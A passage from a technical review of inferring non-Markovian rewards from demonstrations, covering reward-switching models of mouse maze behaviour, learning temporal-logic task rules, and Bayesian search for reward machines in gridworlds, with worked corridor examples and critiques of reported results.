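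Ke and colleagues fit the model by EM to 238 unselected stretches of 500 steps each. Of the versions with and without each kind of memory, the one with both gave the best held-out predictions. It recovered water, home and explore rewards without using the locations of the port or the entrance. In explore mode, the reward was 1.0 for leaving the port, 0.4 for staying there and 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere. Remembering three or four nodes improved prediction further but barely changed the segments. The number of possible states grows quickly with longer memory, since 127 nodes make 16,129 ordered pairs and over two million triples, although many of these are impossible in the maze.

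Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the transition probabilities with a small recurrent neural network, which summarises the history and outputs a probability fₖ for each reward. The probability that reward k was active at a given step is then

P(zₜ = k) = fₖ πₖ(aₜ|sₜ) / Σⱼ fⱼ πⱼ(aₜ|sₜ)

where πₖ is the policy for reward k. EM alternates between this calculation and updates to the network and the rewards.

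| Model | What determines the active reward | Trajectories of thirsty mice | Rewards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Weights that drift over time | 200 selected | Water, home |
| Zhu and colleagues | The previous reward | The same 200 | "Thirsty", "tired" |
| Ke and colleagues | The previous reward and location | 238 unselected | Water, home, explore |
| Sheng and colleagues | The history, summarised by a network | 238, prepared the same way | Water, home, explore |

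Sheng and colleagues report a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model. That corresponds to giving the mouse's actual move a typical probability of about 52% instead of 48%. The comparison may overstate the new model's advantage because, as the paper describes it, the network's input at each step includes the action the model has to predict. Unless the test scores use only earlier actions, the network could select the reward that best fits that action.

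### What a switching model cannot express

A recurrent network can learn to switch from "fetch coffee" to "go to the office" when the agent reaches the coffee machine, so it can reproduce the errand in the corridor. But all four mouse models calculate values as if the current reward will stay active forever, so in these models the demonstrator never plans for the next segment.

Suppose a longer corridor has the office at position 0, the robot at position 5, and coffee machines at positions 3 and 6. The machine at 6 is nearer, but the whole errand takes seven moves using that machine and five using the one at 3, so a demonstrator that wants coffee delivered goes left. A switching model whose first reward is "reach any machine" predicts that the demonstrator will go right. To fit the behaviour, the model must infer that the demonstrator prefers the left-hand machine. If the office later moved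 to position 8, the demonstrator would use the machine at 6 and finish in three moves, but an agent with the inferred preference would still go left and need seven. HIRL's agent can avoid this mistake if its subgoals allow either machine, because progress is part of its state and it plans for the whole task.

Switching models also cannot represent failure at the task. Under a reward with memory, arriving at the office without coffee earns nothing, but a switching model gives that trip the full office reward. The learner then infers that the demonstrator switched goals early.

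The maze has a similar difficulty. Whether the port gives water depends on a 90-second timer, but Ke and colleagues' main model tracks only one previous node. If a mouse leaves the port and returns ten seconds later, the model assigns the same reward as for any other arrival from that node.

### Does better prediction mean the goals are real?

It is encouraging that models with different assumptions all inferred that thirsty mice value the port and the entrance. Ashwood and colleagues found no water map for the mice that weren't thirsty, but those mice also had no port, so the difference could come from either thirst or the presence of water. The thirsty mice also visited the port and the entrance often, so any good description of their movements would highlight both places.

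Predictive accuracy doesn't determine how many goals there are. As Sheng and colleagues raised the number of rewards from one to six, the held-out score on the maze rose each time, from −0.87 to −0.52. They chose three, partly because the maze has two obvious goals and exploration makes a natural third. In recordings of people operating a robot arm, the model separated approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. The score was still rising at six rewards, but they presented four because the extra segments were too brief to interpret. The researchers also chose the names of the goals, and other names could fit the same behavior, since a mouse that heads for the entrance may be tired, full, frightened or bored.

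Simulations offer a more direct check because the true rewards are known. Sheng and colleagues built a grid in which the demonstrator becomes more likely to give up each time it hits a barrier, so its switching depends on a running count. They measured how far the values under each recovered policy were from the true ones:

| Method | Error for "reach the goal" | Error for "give up" |
|---|---|---|
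| Recurrent switching model | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Markov-chain switching model | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Single reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

According to the paper's text, the recurrent model had the lowest error for both intentions, but a single reward had a lower error on the first. Although the recurrent model had the highest held-out likelihood, it was not the best at recovering every goal.

Behaviour may not divide into separate segments. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue that cutting behaviour into discrete units creates artificial boundaries. They describe it as a changing blend of reusable patterns. A mouse grooming its side, for instance, might combine a grooming pattern with a turning one. Behaviour can also change over time for other reasons, such as learning during the recording.

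In a second mouse dataset, the reward itself may contribute little to prediction. Markowitz and colleagues (2023) filmed mice in an empty arena and divided their behaviour into short units such as sniffing, grooming and running. Ke and colleagues treat the current unit as the state and the next unit as the action. Their switching models predicted held-out sequences better than hidden Markov models that learn the transitions between units directly, and they conclude that learning rewards helps. But Cao and colleagues' formula shows that a reward for each pair of units can reproduce any table of transition probabilities, and it can't predict better than the best table. If both kinds of model use the same switching rule, any advantage must come from how they were fitted. The single-reward baseline scored −2.206, slightly worse than guessing uniformly among the nine units, so it probably wasn't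 fitted well.

Adding the previous unit to the reward made predictions worse on this dataset. Ke and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may depend only on the current unit. They also note that they merged repeated units and dropped rare ones, which left uneven gaps in time and may have hidden any dependence on history.

The arena recordings include dopamine levels in part of the brain involved in reward and movement, so inferred rewards can be checked without relying on predictions of behaviour. For Ke and colleagues' five inferred rewards, the correlations with dopamine were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which infers a probability distribution for each reward instead of a single number, found a correlation of about 0.3 on the same recordings. Even the highest correlation leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained.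 Potential shaping makes the correlations harder to interpret, because it can change the reward for every pair of units, and therefore the correlation, without changing the predicted behaviour.

All four labyrinth studies tested their models on held-out trajectories from the same maze. Changing the environment would be a stronger test. If someone moved the water port, a thirsty mouse that found it would presumably start going to the new location. The inferred maps would keep predicting visits to the old location because they attach rewards to particular nodes.

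## Inferring yes-or-no task rules

Unlike a switching model, a task specification can treat a trip to the office without coffee as a failure, because it judges the whole trajectory. It is a rule that sorts trajectories into successes and failures, and it defines a non-Markovian reward:

φ(ξ) = 1 if the trajectory ξ satisfies the rule, and 0 if it does not

A yes-or-no rule scores only complete trajectories, so there is no ambiguity about how the reward is spread over the steps, as there is with potential shaping. The learner still has to work out which rule the demonstrator is following.

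### The recharging task

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot has to reach a yellow tile, where it can recharge, and avoid red tiles, which are lava. Blue tiles are water, and a robot that steps on one must dry off on a brown tile before it recharges. This last requirement needs two bits of memory, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has ever recharged while wet.

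Temporal logic is a formal language for rules like these. It extends ordinary logic ("and", "or", "not", "if") with operators that refer to time. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use three that look back from the current step:

- H a ("historically a"): a has held at every step so far
- P a ("once a"): a has held at least once
- a S b ("a since b"): a has held at every step since b last held

The drying rule is then

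H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown))

In words, whenever the robot is on a yellow tile and has ever been on a blue one, it must not have touched blue since it was last on brown. The sequence blue, brown, yellow satisfies the rule, but brown, blue, yellow breaks it because the robot got wet again after drying. The full task adds H ¬red and P yellow. The coffee errand is P(office ∧ P machine), meaning that at some point the robot was in the office and had already visited the machine.

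Many papers instead use operators that look forward in time. The main ones are G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). For example, G(request ⇒ F response) requires that every request eventually gets a response. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) give an introduction to these operators in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*.

Yes-or-no rules are easy to combine. The reward for "A and B" is the smaller of the two separate rewards, so a trajectory gets 1 only if it satisfies both. Numerical rewards are harder to combine, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found when they applied maximum-entropy IRL to the same grid. They inferred one reward for recharging without touching lava and another for the drying rule. An agent that maximised the average of the two no longer avoided the lava. Taking the smaller reward in each state left a wet robot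 with no incentive to dry off or recharge. Multiplying the rewards almost worked, but it had faults similar to those of a single reward inferred for the whole task. That single reward led a far-sighted agent to cross lava to reach a charger.

The inferred reward was unreliable even in the simpler task, without water. An agent using it behaved correctly on the original grid, but removing one charging tile made its best path run through the lava.

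### Comparing the demonstrator with chance

To score a candidate rule, the learner needs to know how likely the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator were following it. Suppose the demonstrator succeeds with probability p, and an agent choosing actions uniformly at random would succeed with probability q. Many distributions over trajectories have success rate p. As in the path model of Ziebart and colleagues, the method uses the one with the highest entropy, which makes a trajectory's probability proportional to its probability under the transition dynamics times exp(λφ(ξ)). Because φ is either 0 or 1, this simplifies to

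P(ξ) = P_random(ξ) × p/q if ξ succeeds, and P_random(ξ) × (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it fails

The learner estimates p as the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy the rule. Compared with random behaviour, the rule then raises the log-probability of the data, per demonstration, by

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With n demonstrations, a rule's support is proportional to exp(nD).

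In the corridor, for example, suppose each run starts in the middle cell and lasts exactly three moves, so a random agent has eight equally likely runs. The demonstrator goes right, left, left in all ten of its runs. The last column shows the result if it makes a mistake in one of them, going left, right, left and never reaching the machine.

| Candidate rule | Random runs that satisfy it | D, ten correct runs | D, one mistake |
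|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the office after the machine | 1 of 8 | 2.08 | 1.56 |
| Visit both, in any order | 2 of 8 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Visit the office | 5 of 8 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Stay in the corridor | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Every correct run obeys all four rules, but the runs don't support the rules equally. Nobody can leave the corridor, so "stay in the corridor" gives the same predictions as random behaviour, and no number of demonstrations can raise its score. The coffee rule makes each correct run twice as likely as "visit both" does, so after ten correct runs the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the coffee rule. With the mistake included, all ten runs fit "visit the office" and only nine fit the coffee rule, but the odds still favour the coffee rule by about 54,000 to 1.

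The formula needs one more condition. The rule "never deliver coffee" has p = 0 and q = 7/8, which also gives D = 2.08, because breaking a rule far more often than chance is as surprising as keeping it far more often than chance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore discard any rule that the demonstrator satisfies less often than a random agent would.

In the recharging experiment, the robot started with the rules that it had to recharge and avoid lava, and had to infer the drying rule from five demonstrations. A small grammar combined the four colours with the temporal operators to produce 930 candidate rules, including odd ones such as a requirement to be wet before entering lava. Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a rule is quick, but computing q is slow, taking 0.4 seconds per rule on average.

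The method saves time by computing q for only some of the candidate rules. If a strict rule implies a looser one and both fit the same number of demonstrations, the strict rule has the lower q and scores at least as well, so the method can skip the looser one. The search goes from the strictest rules to the loosest, computing q only for rules that fit more demonstrations than their stricter neighbours. It computed q for 172 of the 930 candidates, took about 95 seconds and returned exactly the drying rule.

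### Luck and slippery floors

Like the 2008 path model, this model of the demonstrator wrongly treats lucky outcomes as if the demonstrator could choose them. Suppose the robot can reach the charger by a safe path or along a ledge, where the wind blows it into the lava half the time. With λ = 5, the model predicts that the demonstrator takes the ledge on about a third of its runs and falls on fewer than 1% of those. A learner using this model would misjudge careful demonstrators, and it wouldn't expect a demonstrator to correct its course after a slip.

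Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, replace it with Ziebart and colleagues' corrected model. If ξ is the history so far and ξ′ the history one step later, then

Q(ξ,a) = E[V(ξ′)]

V(ξ) = θφ(ξ) at the end of the run, and log Σ_a exp(Q(ξ,a)) before it

θ serves the same purpose as β. The learner finds it by binary search, raising or lowering it until the predicted success rate matches the demonstrator's. In the ledge example, θ = 5 gives the safe path a value of 5 and the ledge a value of 2.5, so the model predicts that the demonstrator will take the ledge only 8% of the time.

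The corrected model can also learn from failed attempts. In Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's example, an agent heads for a yellow tile while avoiding red ones. It gets blown off course and never arrives, but its actions still indicate what it was trying to do.

The equations run over whole histories, but the computation stays manageable because the learner is always testing a particular rule and only has to track what that rule depends on. Under the coffee rule, it can treat two histories of the same length as the same if the robot ends in the same cell and has made the same progress in collecting and delivering coffee. There are more than a million complete histories of 20 moves, but fewer than 200 combinations of final cell and coffee progress.

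Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia automate this with binary decision diagrams, which are compressed decision trees. The compression merges identical branches and deletes choices that can't affect whether the run succeeds. Deleting a choice between k actions would lower the value by ln k, so the algorithm adds that amount back. They prove that the diagram's size grows at most linearly with the length of the run if a machine with a fixed number of states can check the rule. Unlike state augmentation, this method doesn't require choosing a memory in advance, but somebody has to supply the candidate rules. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) builds on the same model and compares candidates by how surprising the demonstrations would be under each.

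### What successes leave open

Comparing rules with chance favours the strictest rule that fits the demonstrations, which may be far too strict. Suppose the corridor runs last six moves and the demonstrator always fetches the coffee, delivers it and stays in the office. A random agent delivers coffee in 23 of its 64 possible runs, but only one run matches the demonstrator's path exactly. Each demonstration therefore favours "follow exactly this path" over "deliver coffee" by 23 to 1, so more demonstrations of the same kind make the problem worse.

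Leaving such rules out of the candidate set solves this case. A prior that favours short formulas also helps, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia allow for one but leave open how to choose it. Varied demonstrations help because a demonstrator that takes several routes rules out any single path as the requirement. But a habit that every demonstration shares, such as always passing the same side of a table, will look like part of the task no matter how many successful runs the learner receives. To determine whether the habit matters, the learner needs evidence of whether a run without it would also have succeeded.

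Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the learner ask the demonstrator for this information. It knows which labels matter but not how the task combines them. The learner proposes a sequence of labels, such as "buildings, then trees", and the demonstrator tries the sequence in the environment and reports whether it completed the task. Computer scientists call this kind of question a membership query. If the answer is yes, the demonstrator also records several demonstrations of that sequence.

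An algorithm called L* turns the answers into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of labels and accepts or rejects it. The learner adds the automaton's current node to the state and fits a neural-network reward by maximum-entropy IRL. If the resulting policy doesn't succeed often enough, the learner looks for a sequence that the automaton accepts and the environment rejects, or vice versa, and uses this counterexample to start another round of questions.

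The test used a simulated aircraft flying over four types of region. In the hardest task, it had to visit buildings, trees, barrels, stones and then buildings again, and any other order meant failure. The automaton was correct within three rounds on all three tasks. An intermediate version accepted the correct sequence but also wrongly accepted a run that went from buildings to barrels and back to buildings before completing that sequence, a mistake that successful demonstrations alone could not have exposed.

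Memarian and colleagues then measured how often each method completed the task on ten new maps:

| Method | Easiest task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| Learned automaton | 95% | 96% |
| One memory bit per region type | 93% | 11% |
| No memory | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The bottom row is strong evidence that these tasks need memory. The advantage over memory bits is harder to interpret. Memarian and colleagues attribute it to the repeated visit to the buildings, because one bit per region type can't record a second visit. But on the correct route the aircraft has visited zero, one, two, three and then four region types, so the bits differ at every stage and contain enough information to choose the next region. Part of the gap may therefore come from how well each method trained.

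The queries also change the problem, because each answer gives the learner the true yes-or-no reward for a sequence it chooses, including sequences that fail. Ordinary IRL never receives this information. The demonstrator must also be able to carry out failing sequences. This is easy in a simulator, but testing whether lava is forbidden would be expensive with a real robot.

### Choosing the questions

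A person can often judge a run without performing it. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the teacher only labels runs as acceptable or not. The learner lists every temporal-logic formula up to a given size that agrees with the labels so far. It takes the smallest as its hypothesis, picks a rival and searches for a run on which the two disagree. Either label lets the learner discard one of the two, along with every other formula that disagrees with the label. If the search proves that no such run exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking the teacher.

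This method could resolve an ambiguity in the coffee errand, where one demonstration could not show whether the robot needed to remember visiting the machine or only making two moves. Suppose the robot moves left into the office and then left again into the wall. The rule "be in the office after at least two moves" accepts this run, but "be in the office after visiting the machine" rejects it, so a single answer about whether the run completes the task would rule out one of them.

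Roy and Huang prove that the learner will find a rule equivalent to the true one if the list contains the true rule, the search for disagreements is complete, and the learner compares its hypothesis with every remaining rival. After the initial labelled runs, it needs at most one fewer query than there are non-equivalent rules on the list. This bound is weak when there are millions of rules, but the learner needed far fewer queries in practice. They tested 36 target rules, 20 with no restriction on the possible runs and 16 in simulated environments such as a taxi and a locked room. After ten randomly chosen labelled runs, the first group needed 6.2 more queries on average. In the simulated environments, the average total, including the initial runs, was 12.5. The learner found an equivalent rule every time, from as many as 5.1 million generated formulas.

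The results were weaker when the learner took a shortcut and compared its hypothesis with only three rivals before stopping. It succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 unrestricted runs of the experiment, depending on the order of comparison, and in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the environments. It often stopped because all three rivals were rewordings of its hypothesis.

Random testing was a poor safeguard against these failures. If a fixed rule agrees with the teacher on 60 randomly drawn runs, then with 95% confidence it disagrees on at most 5% of runs from the same distribution. But 60 such tests exposed only 3 of the 135 wrong rules in the environments, because the others differed from the true rules on an estimated 0.2% or less of random runs. A rule could pass the test and still be wrong about a rare but important situation.

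Some rules can't be told apart even with perfect questions. In the taxi environment, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" give the same answer on every possible run, since the taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up. Choosing the wrong one does no harm unless the environment changes. The experiments used a simulated teacher that never made mistakes and assumed that the learner knew the size of the true formula to within one symbol.

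### Faulty recordings

Demonstrations can also be wrong because a sensor failed. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for up to k errors in each recording, where an error is one label wrongly present or absent at one step. The method replaces each recording with the group of all sequences that differ from it by at most k such errors. It then looks for the smallest formula that fits at least one sequence in each group, except in a tolerated fraction of groups. Unlike the methods that learn from demonstrations alone, it needs recordings of both good and bad behaviour.

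One experiment used an air-conditioning system with the rule G((hot ∧ occupied) ⇒ X AC), which requires the air conditioning to be on one step after a room is both hot and occupied. In three of four tests with corrupted recordings, the method returned G(AC ⇒ occupied), meaning that the air conditioning runs only in occupied rooms. This reverses the implication and leaves out the heat. A controller that never turned the air conditioning on would satisfy this formula. In the fourth test, the method returned a more complicated formula that was also wrong.

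Fahim and colleagues tried six other rules and judged that their method recovered part of the temporal structure in five. Its results were usually closer to the true rule than those of an older method that assumes the recordings are accurate, but it did not recover the exact rule in any of the ten tests and was generally several times slower. Allowing corrections may be part of why it misses the exact rule, because a wrong but simple formula has more chances to fit when the method considers a group of possible recordings.

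### Who chooses the candidates

In the published NIPS reviews of *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), one reviewer pointed out that the method scores only the rules in a hand-made pool, so its performance depends heavily on how that pool is made. The same reviewer doubted that the method would scale beyond a toy problem. Another noted the lack of experiments with agents that act on the inferred rules.

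The grammar in the recharging experiment partly addresses the first criticism, since it generates hundreds of rules that nobody wrote individually. But it still started from the right four colours and a template that could express the drying rule. If the robot had no label for brown tiles, the method would have returned the best available rule without them. Roy and Huang's list is much larger and less tailored to one task, but its guarantee also depends on the list containing the true rule. Raising the size limit by one symbol for one target produced 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory, and searches over rules with more than two reward values need similar amounts of computation and memory.

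Advice from users can also improve or worsen the inferred rule. The older method in the air-conditioning tests found formulas much closer to the truth once Fahim and colleagues required the formulas to include occupancy and the air conditioning. Roy and Huang let the teacher give hints, such as that something required is missing. Correct hints that narrowed the search saved up to 16% of the queries. Incorrect ones cut the success rate from 100% to between 54% and 74%, because the learner accepted a wrong rule that fitted the labels. Incorrect hints were harmless when they changed only the order in which the learner considered candidate rules. This is a good reason to use uncertain prior knowledge to rank candidates rather than exclude them.

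### Degrees of preference

A yes-or-no rule treats all successes as equally good and all failures as equally bad. The NIPS reviewers said it can't express objectives such as "run as fast as possible". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that such objectives can often be recast as a yes-or-no task in a risky environment. If a runner has some chance of losing at every step, running fast is the best way to satisfy "win the race". With a 1% risk per step, a 50-step run succeeds 61% of the time and a 100-step run 37%, so the shorter run is better under the rule.

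The reply works for a demonstrator that wants speed because delay is risky, but not for one that simply prefers to finish early, because the strength of that preference doesn't depend on the risk. It also leaves two certain successes tied, however long one of them takes.

Signal temporal logic extends temporal logic to continuous measurements and gives each run a graded score called robustness. Tumova and colleagues explain it with a robot told to stay within range of a wifi router. The robot's score is its smallest margin during the run, which is positive if it always stayed in range and negative if it ever left. For "eventually", the score is the largest margin at any time, and for "A and B" it is the lower of the two scores. Weighted versions of the logic let the designer mark some parts of a rule as more important.

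Robustness measures the margin by which a run satisfies a rule, which isn't the same as how much the demonstrator values the run. A robot next to the router scores higher than one near the edge of the router's range, although the demonstrator may not care as long as the connection works. Taking the lower of two scores also makes the result depend on units when one margin is in metres and the other in degrees. For the miner who earns 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, a yes-or-no rule can accept either metal or require platinum, but it can't express that gold is acceptable and platinum slightly better. That requires a reward machine with more than one non-zero reward.

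## Bayesian inference of reward machines

A reward machine outputs a number at every step instead of a single result for the whole run, so it can give 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. It has a finite set of nodes, including a starting node, and two tables. When the machine is at node u and the agent enters a state with label ℓ, the transition table gives the next node, δ(u,ℓ), and the reward table gives the reward, ρ(u,ℓ).

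The full errand in the corridor needs three nodes: "no coffee", "has coffee" and "delivered". The labels are "coffee" for the right-hand cell, "office" for the left-hand cell and "empty" for the middle one. Each entry below shows the next node and the reward:

| Current node | Coffee | Office | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Has coffee, 0 | No coffee, 0 | No coffee, 0 |
| Has coffee | Has coffee, 0 | Delivered, 1 | Has coffee, 0 |
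| Delivered | Delivered, 0 | Delivered, 0 | Delivered, 0 |

If the robot moves right, left, left, it produces the labels coffee, empty, office. The machine moves to "has coffee", stays there, then moves to "delivered", giving rewards of 0, 0 and 1. If the robot goes straight to the office, the machine stays at "no coffee" and the reward is 0.

The product process combines the machine with the environment. Its states are pairs (s,u) of an environment state and a node. If L(s′) is the label of state s′, then

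T′((s′,u′)|(s,u),a) = T(s′|s,a) if u′ = δ(u,L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

R′((s,u),a,(s′,u′)) = ρ(u,L(s′))

The robot moves as before, and the labels determine the node. The result is a Markov decision process with a Markovian reward, so the Bellman equation applies again. The corridor has nine such pairs, but a robot that starts in the middle can reach only five before the run ends.

### Learning a machine from observed rewards

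Most research on learning reward machines assumes that the agent receives rewards and can check a candidate machine against them. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019), the agent trains with its current machine until a run earns rewards that differ from the machine's predictions. The learner stores that run as a counterexample, then looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards of every stored run.

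Suppose the agent's first stored run in the corridor is right, left, left. A one-node machine that gives a reward of 1 for the office fits this run. The agent then goes straight to the office and gets 0, which rules that machine out, because a single node can't give both 0 and 1 for the same label. A two-node machine can fit both runs, but the switch between nodes could happen on "coffee" or on "empty". The run left, right, left rules out the switch on "empty", because that machine predicts a reward of 1 at the end and the agent gets 0.

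No known algorithm quickly finds the smallest machine that fits the stored runs in every case, because deciding whether one with at most k nodes exists is NP-complete. Xu and colleagues translate this question into a logical formula for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each formula to a solver. For larger problems, they use faster approximate methods. In one of their tests, a simulated car earned a reward only if it reached its destination and obeyed the right-of-way rules along the way. Their agent found an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps, while the two methods they compared it with still earned almost no reward after two million.

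Demonstrations contain no rewards, so the learner can't rule out a reward machine by comparing its rewards with recorded ones. It can only estimate how likely the demonstrator's actions would be if the demonstrator were pursuing that machine's rewards.

Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, simplify the problem by having a person design the machine but leave the reward values blank. Their method infers only these values from demonstrations. In their example task, an agent must find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up an object. With a standard machine and hand-picked values, agents had learned nothing useful after five million steps. The best results came from a machine that could also count events and had inferred values. But the person designing the machine must still decide what it keeps in memory,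 which is the hardest part of the coffee errand to infer.

### Inferring a machine from actions

Topper and colleagues infer both tables from behaviour alone, by extending Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method. Each item in their data is a triple (s,λ,a), where λ is the sequence of labels that the demonstrator had encountered before it took action a in state s. For each candidate machine M, the learner runs λ through the machine to find the node u where the demonstrator would have been. The triple then becomes an ordinary state-action pair in M's product process. The learner solves that process for its optimal Q-values and applies the noisy-rational model:

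P(D|M) ∝ Πᵢ exp(βQ_M((sᵢ,uᵢ),aᵢ)) / Σ_a exp(βQ_M((sᵢ,uᵢ),a))

This is the same likelihood as in the Markovian case, except that each candidate machine sorts the recorded actions into states differently.

The two machines from the previous example show how actions can provide evidence in place of rewards. Suppose γ = 0.9, β = 50 and the demonstration is right, left, left. If the machine switches on "coffee", going right first has value 0.81 and going left first has value 0.66, so the demonstrator almost certainly goes right. If it switches on "empty", the robot only has to leave the middle cell and come back before it enters the office. Both directions then have value 0.81, and the demonstrator goes right half the time. The other two moves are equally likely under both machines. Each demonstration therefore favours the correct machine, "coffee", by 2 to 1, and ten demonstrations favour it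 by about 1,000 to 1.

Actions are much less informative about extra rewards. Suppose a third machine matches the correct one but also gives 1 for picking up the coffee. The best behaviour is the same, but the extra reward makes the first move more attractive and raises its probability from 99.95% to almost exactly 100%, so the data slightly favour the wrong machine.

The prior makes such additions less probable. Topper and colleagues give each entry in the reward table a probability of 3/4 of being zero, and each entry in the transition table a probability of 3/5 of leading back to the same node. They split the remaining probability evenly among the alternatives. With two possible reward values, adding the reward for picking up coffee makes a machine a third as probable a priori, and under Bayes' rule it would take about 2,400 identical demonstrations to offset this. Like the Laplacian prior,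 this one favours sparse rewards, but it also favours machines that rarely change node.

### Searching through billions of machines

A machine with n nodes and m labels has nm entries in each table. Each entry in the transition table can take n values, and each entry in the reward table can take G values if there are G possible rewards. The number of machines is therefore

(nG)^(nm)

With three nodes, four labels and two reward values, roughly the size of the coffee gridworld, there are 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, possible reward machines, though some differ only in the names of their nodes. Adding one node, one label and one reward value raises the count to about 4 × 10²¹.

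The search that found the drying rule in the recharging task can't handle this many candidates, because it first has to check every pair to see whether one implies the other. Its 930 rules made about 432,000 pairs, but 2.2 billion machines would make more than 10¹⁸. Topper and colleagues estimate that comparing even a few million candidates would take weeks or months, so they didn't run the older method for comparison.

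Averaging many sampled rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir do, doesn't work for reward machines either, because two machines whose transitions lead to different nodes have no sensible average. Topper and colleagues instead look for a single best machine by simulated annealing, a random search that often accepts worse candidates early on and does so less often later.

The search starts from a random machine. At each step it changes each entry in both tables with some probability, making at least one change. That probability starts at 0.5 and falls until only one or two entries change on average. In early experiments the search changed one entry at a time and got stuck, because improvements often need several changes at once. In the corridor, for example, a transition to "has coffee" doesn't improve the fit until that node also has a reward for reaching the office. The search rejects any machine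 that has unreachable nodes or only zero rewards.

The standard rule accepts a new machine M₂ in place of M₁ with probability min(1, r^(1/τ)), where r is the ratio of their posterior probabilities and τ is a "temperature" that falls during the search. High temperatures are necessary here. With β = 50 and thousands of recorded actions, even similar machines can have enormously different likelihoods, and the search would otherwise almost never accept a worse one. But a high temperature also flattens the prior. At 100,000, the starting value for the coffee gridworld, a 3-to-1 preference shrinks to 1.00001 to 1. Topper and colleagues therefore apply the temperature only to the likelihood:

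P(accept) = min(1, [P(D|M₂)/P(D|M₁)]^(1/τ) × P(M₂)/P(M₁))

The temperature never falls to 1, where the rule would match the true posterior. Its lowest value, which the method uses for the final ranking, is between 50 and 300, depending on the task. In the coffee gridworld, dividing the log-likelihood by 300 gives the 10,000 or so recorded actions the weight of about 33. The method therefore favours simple machines more than Bayes' rule would, and the machine it returns may not be the most probable one under the noisy-rational model. The method also gives no measure of how confident the learner should be.

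### Results on three gridworlds

Topper and colleagues tested the method on the recharging task, the coffee gridworld with decorations to avoid, and a version with two coffee machines. In that version, delivering strong coffee earns 2 and delivering weak coffee earns 1. They ran three searches for each task and kept the best machine. They then computed the optimal policy for that machine and measured its average reward over 100 runs:

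| | Recharging | Coffee | Two coffees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstrations | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Steps per demonstration | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines sampled per search | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Demonstrator's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The learner can beat the demonstrator because the noisy-rational model allows for mistakes in the demonstrations. In the corridor with β = 10, a demonstrator pursuing the correct machine's rewards makes the right first move only 82% of the time. The model accounts for these errors, so they don't greatly reduce the correct machine's probability. Once the learner has that machine, it can take the best action every time. In the two-coffee task, the demonstrator's average of 1.37 means it sometimes delivered weak coffee or none, whereas the learner always delivered strong coffee.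 In the coffee gridworld, each move has a 10% chance of slipping sideways, which is presumably why even the learner averaged only 0.68.

These scores show that the inferred machines lead to good behaviour in the original gridworlds. But Topper and colleagues' supplement compares them with the true machines, and only one of the three, the coffee machine, was exactly right. The recharging machine gave a reward for reaching the charger and none for touching lava, but it also rewarded recharging while wet. The learner still scored 1.0 because its best route didn't cross any water.

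Topper and colleagues attribute the missing rule to the demonstrator rarely recharging while wet. The temperature may also have contributed, since it gave 25,000 recorded actions the weight of about 125. More data of the same kind won't always help. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) study two models of an environment that assign the same probability to everything a given policy can produce. They prove that the odds between the models always stay at the prior odds, even if the policy visits every node. The same arithmetic applies to two reward machines that assign the same probability to each recorded action.

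In the two-coffee task, the inferred machine had one wrong transition. Stepping on a decoration while carrying strong coffee should end the task in failure, but the inferred machine moved to the node for carrying weak coffee. An agent using it would expect a reward of 1 for walking through a decoration and 2 for going around. With γ = 0.9, it would walk through whenever going around took at least seven extra moves, and earn nothing. The original gridworld required no detour that long, so the error didn't affect the learner's score.

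### Fewer assumptions

Topper and colleagues' method is given the number of nodes, the possible reward values and the labels in advance. They suggest letting the search add and remove nodes, but they didn't try it. The method also solves a new product process for every machine it samples, which is practical only in small environments. Its settings need tuning too, and Topper and colleagues advise raising β if the inferred machine fits the data poorly.

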